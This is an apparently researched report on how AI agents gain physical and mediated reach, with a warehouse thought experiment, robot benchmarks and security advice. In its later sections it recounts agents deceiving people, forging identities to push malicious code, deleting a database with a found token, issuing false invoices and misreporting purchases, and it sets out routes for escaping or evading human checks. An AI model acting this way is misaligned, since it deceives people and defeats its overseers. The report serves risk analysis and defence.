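The robodog that nearly hit the table was part of a test of how much Anthropic's model Claude could help people who knew little about robots. Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers into two teams of four and gave one team access to Claude. Both teams had to connect to a robodog, read its sensors, write a program to steer it, and get it to fetch a beach ball, first under human control and then by itself.

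The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. Claude was mainly an adviser. It wrote much of the code, but people decided what to run, and their arithmetic error caused the robot to run away. The experiment involved only two teams on one day, so it gives at best a rough idea of the benefit.

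Before that test, Anthropic had checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the work alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. By the following June, a newer model could do the work. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 and ran three trials. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, it averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the human team that used Claude and 361 minutes for the team that didn't.

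This time Claude could send movement commands itself, but a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and allowed the model to go on to each new task. None of the tasks required Claude to work out how to move the robot's individual joints. The program it wrote could get behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but didn't have enough control to bring it back. People using a hand controller had brought it back by watching the ball drift and correcting their next push. Ilie and colleagues thought Claude could probably write a working program, given more time and better supporting software.

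### Newer models and robots

Language models became much better at operating robots in the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. In August the best system could complete a quarter of their tasks reliably, meaning at least four times out of five. By November the best system could do so for 43% of them, after a rise of only eight percentage points in the whole previous year. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Robots are still slow, though, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

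A model's performance can depend on how it is allowed to control equipment. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra steered the arms using camera images, it picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a menu of preset motions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts, even though the test was easier. A menu is easier to make safe because engineers can check every motion beforehand, but it may greatly reduce performance. People still had to adapt the system to Astra's slow responses, and each attempt cost about $5.

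Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The test involved no physical actuation, but it is evidence of skill that a model could use once someone connects it to a real robot.

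Tests suggest that a model's own refusal is also a weak barrier to dangerous commands. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI systems controlled real robot arms. Testers asked them to do five hazardous tasks over 300 trials. The systems explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) mentions stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. Its 97% figure doesn't match the 22 refusals, which are 7% of 300, so the two reports may cover different trials. People chose the tasks and supplied the objects, and the test doesn't measure how often anyone would make such requests in a real workplace.

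Models can also do harm without a harmful request if they misunderstand their surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about the situations, but much less well when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the results suggest that a factory owner shouldn't rely on a model's good answers to written safety questions.

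### Instruments and buildings

In August 2026 Anthropic began a limited trial of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (Anthropic, 2026) says that connecting equipment usually takes weeks or months, and that the standard cuts this to hours or minutes. Agents can use it to operate microscopes, robotic arms and devices that dispense liquids, and to adjust settings while an experiment runs. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the standard works with any company's models but that only a handful of companies have access.

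In the four published pilots, the agent wrote a fixed script that then ran without the agent, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*. The agent chose the settings in advance, and people could inspect the script before using it. A fixed script also behaves the same way each time, while a language model may not.

Strands Agents, a project that makes software for building agents, says that under the standard each device declares its permitted ranges, interlocks and emergency stops, and agents work within them by default. This should prevent many careless commands, but declaring a limit doesn't enforce it. If a driver program checks the limits, but the agent can edit the file that lists them or reach the device by another route, the protection is much weaker than a switch wired into the machine.

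AI systems were choosing settings for buildings well before there were agents based on language models. In 2016 Google DeepMind had a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. By 2018 a newer version changed the settings itself. Every five minutes it chose new ones, using neural networks that predicted energy use from thousands of sensor readings. The existing local controllers still ran the pumps and fans, and they checked the new settings against safety limits before acting on them. Operators could return to ordinary automation at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%.

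### What security agencies advise

In December 2025 nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary advice for organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was one of the lead authors, so this report refers to the advice as CISA's.

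CISA's guidance is firmest about safety, meaning the prevention of physical harm. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. One such decision is whether the pressure in a boiler is high enough to shut it down. A language model could still suggest when to service the boiler.

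For other kinds of control, CISA recommends limiting how much AI runs equipment without a person involved, for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. Its advice gets stricter as the AI gets more control. When AI only reads data, CISA prefers that the plant send the data out, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant. When AI recommends changes, they should go through the operator's usual approval process. When AI changes the control logic itself, safety thresholds or other sensors should trigger human intervention, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. Every process that uses AI also needs a way to fall back to ordinary automation or manual operation.

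CISA also warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to take over and run equipment by hand, and that frequent false alarms can distract them. It suggests training them to check the AI against other evidence, including what they can see, hear or feel. A warehouse manager who hasn't set the cooling by hand for two years may spend much of those four hours working out how to do it.

The advice is based on engineering judgement, with no reported trials, and predates the models that now lead the robot tests. Those models' results don't yet undermine it. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 39 of 100 simulated attempts to load a dishwasher, far more than the one in ten that the lowest grade of IEC 61508 allows, although loading a dishwasher isn't a safety function. Speed also remains a problem.

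### The case for wider automation

The same agencies expect AI to save money, improve decisions and make operations more efficient. CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, said that AI's promise "must be matched with vigilance" (Beard, 2025, *CISA and partners release guidance on integrating artificial intelligence for operational technology*).

In research, the main argument for letting agents control equipment is that it allows more experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that progress in much of the life sciences is limited by how quickly scientists can test an idea, learn from the result and try again. Smith and colleagues believe that they could not have tested so many mixtures so quickly without an automated laboratory run by a language model. Most of that work was repetitive, its limits were easy to write down, and a mistake usually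 spoiled only one small plate, whereas mistakes in most industrial processes do more damage.

Waiting for a person can be dangerous as well. If the compressor for room B fails at two in the morning, an agent that can start a backup unit may save the fish while the manager sleeps. Requiring approval for every command would use up some of the time available to save them. People also make mistakes, as the team with the runaway robodog did.

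The warehouse owner can set different rules for different commands. Extra cooling within the permitted range mostly wastes electricity, but too little cooling can destroy the stock. The owner could therefore let the agent start the backup unit or lower a set point on its own, and require a person's approval for any command that would let a room get warmer.

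## How one kind of reach produces another

Suppose the warehouse owner goes further and takes the set-point tool away from the agent. The agent can no longer directly change the temperature in room B, but it can still send email and pay suppliers. A contractor or an employee could turn the dial at its request, so the owner has made a thaw less likely but hasn't ruled it out.

### Direct and mediated reach

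Since the owner removed the tool, the agent can affect the cooling only if a person or another system acts on its output. The cooling has therefore moved from the agent's direct reach to its mediated reach.

An intermediary can be software, for example when a factory's system accepts an order and starts a machine before anyone has read the order. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account, the intermediary is always a person, such as a doctor who reviews the diagnoses that a medical AI suggests.

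An agent with the set-point tool has unmediated control of the cooling, even though the refrigeration controller also acts on what the agent sends. The controller belongs to the same company and carries out any valid command that comes with the right credential. Another firm controls the factory's system and can set it to refuse what the agent sends.

An agent *converts* one kind of reach into another when it uses an ability it has to gain one it lacks. Each conversion takes time or money, and most give someone a chance to refuse or notice.

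### Information into credentials

The PocketOS agent turned read access into the power to delete a database when it found a token in an unrelated file. A search like that takes little effort and can finish in seconds. No person is involved who might become suspicious and refuse, so only the receiving system can block the request, by checking what the token is for, and Railway's system didn't. An administrator might notice the search in an access log, but probably not before the agent has used what it found.

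Owners can make this conversion harder. A token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it the next day, and a login that also needs a code from someone's phone means a person has to take part.

### Money into labour and goods

The best-known case of an AI model hiring a person dates from 2023. ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When OpenAI first mentioned the test, few details were public, and Vice reported that GPT-4 had tricked a person into doing a task for it.

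ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much people helped GPT-4. Researchers gave it an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, along with a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. They also told it to hire someone to open an account with a company that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. A researcher operated the browser, carrying out GPT-4's typed commands and describing each page in text.

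GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account within about 15 minutes. Logging in required solving another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed passing it to a copy of itself, so the researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker could solve it. The worker solved one puzzle and then asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not a robot and that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved a second puzzle, but it had expired by the time GPT-4 returned to the login page. The researcher then ended the test.

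The bill was $28.64 before the tip, and the chat took about an hour. The worker got suspicious and could have refused at any point, but agreed to help after one false answer. The test is good evidence that a little money and a plausible message could buy a stranger's help, though it does little to show that a 2023 model could have arranged this alone.

Agents can now hire people without a researcher acting for them. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, accepts job posts through an API and an MCP server and holds the payment until the work is done. More than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to the platform's own count, cited in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The agents that hire them usually act for a company or a developer.

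*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 job posts that were public on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median post drew 29 applications. About a third of the posts came through the API or the MCP server. People can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI wrote the posts. However, one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another account, connected through MCP, posted a job that involved delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time.

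Many people applied, but posters had marked only 37 of the 303 jobs as completed. The study gives conflicting counts of filled places, but even the higher one is under 3% of the 12,049 on offer. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page and did the work, but was neither accepted nor paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing. All this comes from the site's first weeks, so a more settled marketplace may work better. RentAHuman has since described live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat, in its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator.

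Workers would have had difficulty telling whether a software agent had posted a job, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including every one that had used the API or the MCP server. Some posts offered $12 to $15 for each new email account, for up to 100 accounts, which would turn money into credentials. The platform could screen posts with seven simple rules, such as looking for phrases about creating accounts, which would have flagged 52 posts with one false alarm. However, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after studying the same posts, and a poster who knew the rules could reword a job to avoid them.

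Andon Labs, which took part in the office shop trial with Anthropic, has since let agents recruit staff. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a profitable shop in San Francisco. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them after the job, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. It also hired two full-time workers. RetailWire reports that the interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, that about half of the applicants got offers, and that Luna did not mention being an AI unless someone asked.

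People supplied much of what Luna needed to turn money into labour, including a company's financial and legal backing. A person had to sign the lease in front of a notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Andon Labs obtained the permits and committed to rent of $7,500 a month, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, and its staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after the company told it to look up its own attendance policy. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

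Staff can notice a bad purchase, though sometimes too late. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The baristas pointed this out and later set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for the agent's odder purchases, according to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

### Messages into other people's actions

An agent can send a message with almost no effort, and the reply may come in minutes or never. The recipient can ignore the message, show it to someone else, or refuse the request.

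Recent experiments suggest that a fair number of people will do what a language model encourages them to do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two experiments with 14,779 people. Talking to a model raised the share who signed a real petition by up to 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no correlation between a model's effect on people's opinions and its effect on their behaviour, so the many earlier studies that measured only opinions may not reliably predict what people will do.

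Another experiment compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. AI changed people's attitudes more than the canvassers did, and it was also better at getting people to give real money to charity, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

Older evidence is less striking. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared the persuasiveness of messages written by models and by people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero, although results varied widely between studies. For mediated reach, it may not matter much whether models are more persuasive than people, because a model that is only as persuasive as an ordinary colleague can still write to every employee at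 once.

None of these figures measures how likely a warehouse employee is to warm a room full of fish when asked. Signing a petition takes seconds and seems harmless, whereas the employee could lose their job for warming the room and can call a manager before deciding.

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could attack computer systems. The agents had internet access, and some of the developers' safety filters were turned off. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

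AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and found no resulting harm. It can't yet tell how far the agent treated the situation as fictional. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts, so reading public information gave them credentials.

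### A purchase order into machine work

An agent can also buy the use of a machine. Suppose it sends a design for a steel bracket to an online workshop. The workshop's software checks that its milling machine can cut the shape, quotes £80 and takes payment, and the machine then cuts the bracket. The agent has made a binding transaction, and the cutting is within its mediated reach because the workshop's software commands the machine.

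Automated laboratories like Ginkgo's could sell experiments in the same way, though people there still do some of the work by hand.

The workshop or the buyer's bank can refuse the order, and a technician who loads the steel may notice something strange about the part. But if the only check is automatic, it probably covers whether the machine can make the bracket and not what the bracket is for. Ordering a part this way may therefore raise fewer questions than hiring a person would.

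Control of physical equipment is also less widely available. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, joked that the company had yet to find an API for a coffee maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The café therefore needs baristas.

### Routes as a graph

These conversions form a *graph*, a set of points joined by links. Each point is something the agent can use or affect, such as a bank card, a contractor or the temperature in room B. Each link is a conversion with some chance of success. A *route* is a chain of links from something the agent already has to something it could bring about.

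A route works only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances along it, where each figure assumes that the earlier links have worked. Suppose the agent, which has no access to the cooling controls, tries to warm room B by hiring a contractor. The chance that a contractor takes the job is 0.9. The chance that the contractor gets into the building is 0.8, and the chance that the change then escapes the duty manager's notice is 0.7. The route succeeds with a probability of

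0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

The agent could instead email an employee. The employee reads the message with a probability of 0.9, and the chance that the employee then makes the change and the manager misses it is 0.3. That gives

0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

If the two routes are independent, the agent fails only when both fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.504) × (1 − 0.27) = 1 − 0.496 × 0.73 ≈ 0.64.

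So an agent with no access to the controls would have nearly a two-in-three chance of warming the room. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good general estimates of the real ones. A company could measure some of its own, for example by sending staff fake requests and counting how many comply.

Long routes often fail even when each link usually works. If five links each work nine times out of ten, the whole route works only 59% of the time. Delays also add up, which matters if there is a deadline. In the TaskRabbit test, the worker solved the puzzle, but the route failed because the answer arrived too late.

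### One check on both routes

The 0.64 figure assumes that the routes fail independently, but the same duty manager is the last check on both. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the manager isn't watching the temperature that night. The employee's 0.3 is then the product of that 0.7 and a chance of about 0.43 that the employee agrees.

If the manager is watching, both routes fail together. If not, the contractor succeeds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the employee with a probability of about 0.9 × 0.43 ≈ 0.39. The chance that at least one route succeeds is therefore

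0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.39)] ≈ 0.7 × 0.83 ≈ 0.58.

Each route is as likely to work as before, but the chance that at least one works has fallen from 0.64 to 0.58. The gap grows as the agent finds more routes. With 20 independent routes like these, success would be almost certain, but if they all end with the same manager, the chance cannot exceed 0.7.

A shared check is therefore a good place to spend money. If the company banned contractors, the employee route would still succeed 27% of the time. If it made sure the manager was watching nine nights out of ten, the combined chance of success for both routes would drop to about 8%. However, the check depends on one person. On a night when the manager isn't watching, the chance is 83%, and an agent that can read the staff rota could pick that night.

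A failed attempt can also affect later attempts. Suppose the agent tries the contractor first, and half of its failures there lead someone to warn the staff, after which no employee will help. The overall chance of success is then 0.504 + 0.496 × 0.5 × 0.27 ≈ 0.57, even without a shared manager.

AISI's incident is an example of a shared check. Besides pressing the maintainer, the agent had sent files to other people and left instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. On 28 July AISI's security team got an alert about traffic through Tor, a network that hides its origin. Staff stopped every run of the evaluation within an hour, which closed all these routes at once. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and until the alert, the outcome depended on the people the agent had approached.

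### Is money as good as hands?

For lawful, familiar jobs that can wait a day or two, an agent that can hire people seems to be nearly as capable as one that can operate equipment itself. The painters Luna hired in San Francisco had no reason to turn down ordinary paid work, and the walls ended up as well painted as if Luna had controlled a robot.

Asking people to do physical work is a poor substitute for controlling equipment directly when timing matters. For example, keeping a robot upright can take 50 corrections a second, which is too fast for emails to a contractor. Suppliers may also not answer. Luna, an Andon Labs agent, complains of this in *On Running a Real Business*, a post about its shop, Andon Market. Luna also has to ask staff or the company to move goods. Agents cause delays too. When about 25 Fortune journalists placed orders with another Andon Labs agent, it recorded items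 as bought that it hadn't bought, then ordered everything the night before the event.

People can also act as a safeguard by refusing to do something harmful, but this offers less protection if the agent can ask someone else. Suppose a suspicious job on RentAHuman attracts the median 29 applicants, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing once they learn the details. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. An agent could also divide a harmful job into parts that look innocent. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a possible scheme in which one worker opens accounts and another uses them to pose as someone else, with neither aware of the other. They did not observe anyone doing this.

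A refusal removes only one helper, but a report can lead the platform to close the account and stop every job the agent has posted. If each of the 29 applicants has a 5% chance of reporting the job, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or about 77%. Both percentages are rough, because applicants who read the same words will tend to react alike.

The objection is therefore strongest where people can notice that something is wrong and know whom to tell. At the warehouse, the owner could give staff and contractors a number to call before they act on any request to warm a room. The owner could also keep the control panel locked and give the only key to the duty manager.

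## Which kind of reach matters for which risk

Locking the control panel protects the fish, but it wouldn't have stopped the mistaken order for 4,000 pallets of haddock. That order could cost the company £8 million, while the prawns in room B are worth £200,000. The warehouse agent can therefore do far more damage with its ordering tool than with its cooling controls, even though placing an order doesn't physically move anything.

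### What makes a harm large

The size of a harm depends partly on how badly each victim suffers (its severity) and how many victims there are (its scale). Speed matters because people need time to notice a problem and respond. Two other factors are how much of the damage people can undo (its reversibility) and how likely a person or safeguard is to stop the agent before it acts or while the damage is still growing.

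Some financial losses grow at a roughly steady rate until someone intervenes. The final loss is then

L = r × t × (1 − f),

where r is the loss per hour, t is the number of hours before someone stops it, and f is the share the victim gets back. Suppose the agent wastes £490 every ten minutes, or £2,940 an hour. The manager notices after eight hours, and the shops refund three-quarters of the money. The company loses 2,940 × 8 × 0.25 = £5,880. An alert after one hour would have cut this to £735.

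Other harms don't grow steadily. A cold store can go without cooling for hours before any fish spoils, and then all of it may spoil. A death can't be reversed, so f is zero.

An owner can't work out any of these quantities from the kind of reach alone. For example, publishing a patient's medical notes is irreversible even though it moves no equipment, whereas switching on a light is actuation and anyone can undo it in a second.

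### Seven risks

A kind of reach is *necessary* for a harm if an agent could not cause the harm without it. It is *sufficient* if an agent could cause the harm with it alone, given enough skill and weak enough safeguards. A kind of reach that is neither may still make the harm more likely or more severe.

The table covers only what an agent does through its direct reach, except in the row on weapons, where a person builds them. "Escape" here means an AI system runs copies of itself where its owners can't shut them down.

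| Risk | Reading | Digital change | Transacting | Actuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Sufficient: requests can carry data out | Sufficient: can make a private folder public | Worsens: can buy more data | Worsens: can aim a camera |
| Fraud | Worsens: finds victims and plausible details | Sufficient: can send false invoices | Sufficient: can spend from someone else's account | Rarely matters |
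| Market disruption | Worsens: shows when a market is fragile | Sufficient at an exchange: can corrupt its records | Sufficient: can flood a market with orders | Rarely matters |
| Sabotage | Worsens: finds the weak point | Sufficient: can delete records | Sufficient: can cancel a vital contract | Sufficient: can ruin stock or machines |
| Injury | Worsens: shows where people are | Worsens: can hide a warning | Worsens: can buy dangerous goods | Necessary and sufficient |
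| Help with weapons | Worsens: finds missing information | Worsens: can run design software | Worsens: can buy materials | Worsens: can do laboratory work |
| Escape from human control | Necessary: must obtain a copy of the model | Necessary: must install and run the copy | Worsens: can rent computers | Worsens: can keep its machines running |

An agent that can read information and make digital changes has all the reach it needs to escape. Few other entries are marked "necessary", because most harms can happen in more than one way. An owner who withholds one kind of reach therefore usually reduces a risk without removing it.

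Agents have already caused some of these harms. Stein cites cases in which criminals tricked agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In other cases, agents exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake. Stein also describes how banking agents that all withdraw money at once could cause an "agent bank run", but considers such dangers mostly theoretical so far.

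Fraud is listed under digital change, which may look surprising because fraud is about money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a case. The company gave seven agents $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them running for 72 hours. An agent based on the model Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

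An invoice for work that nobody ordered creates no debt, so the agent had made no binding transaction with these people. A transaction would have occurred only if a victim paid the bill, so a cap on the agent's own spending would not have prevented it. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, and the seven agents earned nothing.

### A $460 million loss with no equipment involved

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in its trading software. The software used no AI and controlled no equipment. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

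Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. Knight's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch for a different purpose. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, customers' orders reached that server and switched on Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending new orders long after it had filled the original ones.

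In about 45 minutes, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in others. Because the trades were with other investors, Knight couldn't undo them by correcting its own records. It lost the $460 million on these positions.

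Other investors were affected too, with some getting worse prices than they otherwise would have and others getting better ones. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

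The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. If they grew at a steady rate over the 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. No employee could have reacted that fast, but an automatic block could have kept the loss very small. Knight's engineers made things worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which let orders activate Power Peg there as well.

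The exchanges had already accepted Knight as a broker entitled to trade. A language model with the same access could make the same kind of mistake without controlling any physical equipment.

### A dangerous machine that can do little harm

Suppose the warehouse has a baler, a machine that crushes cardboard boxes into blocks. Its steel ram could kill someone, and the company lets the agent start the machine. A switch on the loading door cuts the power to the ram whenever the door is open, and the agent can't change or bypass this switch.

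If the agent goes wrong and starts the baler at random all day, the interlock lets the ram move only while the door is closed, so the company gets some badly packed cardboard. If the agent sends a start command once a year while someone is reaching inside, and the interlock fails on one such occasion in 10,000, the company should expect an average of one accident every 10,000 years. The same agent's account with Northern Fish, however, may have no spending limit.

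The comparison depends on the baler's door interlock working. If an employee tapes down the door switch to save time, the baler becomes the most dangerous thing the agent can reach. It is also harder to protect people from a mobile robot in a shop than from a baler, because the robot has no door to keep them away from its moving parts.

RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from acting for a hostile AI. It expects the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing good practice could reduce the risks if people apply it properly.

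People have some reason to fear physical reach most, even though it is not always the worst kind, because a machine can kill someone. A company can insure against a bad trade, but no payment can reverse a death. An owner who ranks tools only by how much money each could lose would probably protect an account that places orders but leave a baler poorly protected.

### Weapons: knowledge and hands-on work

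A language model can help someone make a weapon by answering questions from what it learned in training, without any of the four kinds of reach. The person still has to obtain materials and do the work. How dangerous the answers are depends on whether the person's main obstacle is a lack of knowledge or one of these other steps.

The evidence on knowledge is fairly clear. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compared models with people who have doctorates on problems that come up in laboratory experiments. On the biology problems, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which implies a score of a little over 80%.

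Models can also write *protocols*, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. The institute asked people without a scientific background to write one for a difficult procedure with viruses. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable protocol as those who used only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The model group's odds would be 0.25 × 4.7 ≈ 1.18, a success rate of about 54%.

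There is less evidence on hands-on work. The institute reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That link may partly reflect effort, since a determined novice might ask more questions and work more carefully. The institute has confirmed in a laboratory that some protocols written by models are workable. However, when it asked models to design a *plasmid*, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, they could find the pieces but often failed to join them in the right order.

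The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic, one of these companies, tightened its protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The report also says it is hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hold people back.

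A model's refusals are the main safeguard on knowledge, and they have improved unevenly. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. This took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. If a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, anyone can remove its refusals.

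Withholding specialised software may also offer less protection as agents improve at programming. Some developers keep details of biological AI tools private to prevent misuse, but an agent that could rebuild the tools from limited public information would undermine that precaution. The institute's paper *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can do this.

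Other kinds of reach would let an agent do some of the person's work. With a payment tool it could order materials, and with an automated laboratory it could run experiments. Giving an agent these tools could therefore matter more than giving it another textbook, at least for a user who lacks practical skill. However, a supplier can ask what the order is for and refuse it, and a laboratory can check each experiment and refuse it before its machines start.

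### The argument for withholding actuators

Owners who fear a catastrophe might want to keep agents away from equipment altogether. Their reasoning could go like this:

1. A catastrophe requires physical effects.
2. An agent without actuators cannot produce physical effects.
3. Therefore, withholding actuators from agents prevents catastrophe.

The first premise is true if "catastrophe" means an event that kills a large part of humanity, because people die of physical causes. It is less convincing if the word also covers a collapse of the banking system or a permanent loss of political freedom. An agent could start either of these by changing records or making trades, even though they would eventually have physical consequences.

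The second premise is true of direct reach, which is why the table lists "necessary" under injury. It is false if reach includes what an agent gets other people to do. The agent that hires a contractor to warm room B has no actuator, but the room still gets warm. The premise therefore doesn't support the conclusion, which requires it to hold for both kinds of reach.

#### RAND's four requirements

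In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer describes a study he led at RAND of what AI would need to cause human extinction. His team started with the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Disease could plausibly cause extinction, though an AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but a huge deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases could. The team found that none of these could happen by accident.

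According to Vermeer, an AI would need to meet four requirements, and would fail if it lacked any one of them:

- It has the objective of causing extinction.
- It controls the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It can persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing.
- It can keep going after the people who support it have gone.

The four requirements are not independent barriers. An AI that met the third could use it to meet the second, by getting people to run the chemical plant. The second requirement is therefore a weaker reason to withhold actuators than it seems.

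The study also has a very strict standard for extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people wouldn't meet it, because more than 800,000 would survive. An AI could cause a lesser catastrophe, even one that killed billions, without meeting the fourth requirement, which is being able to operate after society collapses. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) says the same study found that AI could cause considerable devastation if people gave it the aim, the access and the power to decide.

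#### Hiring and persuading people

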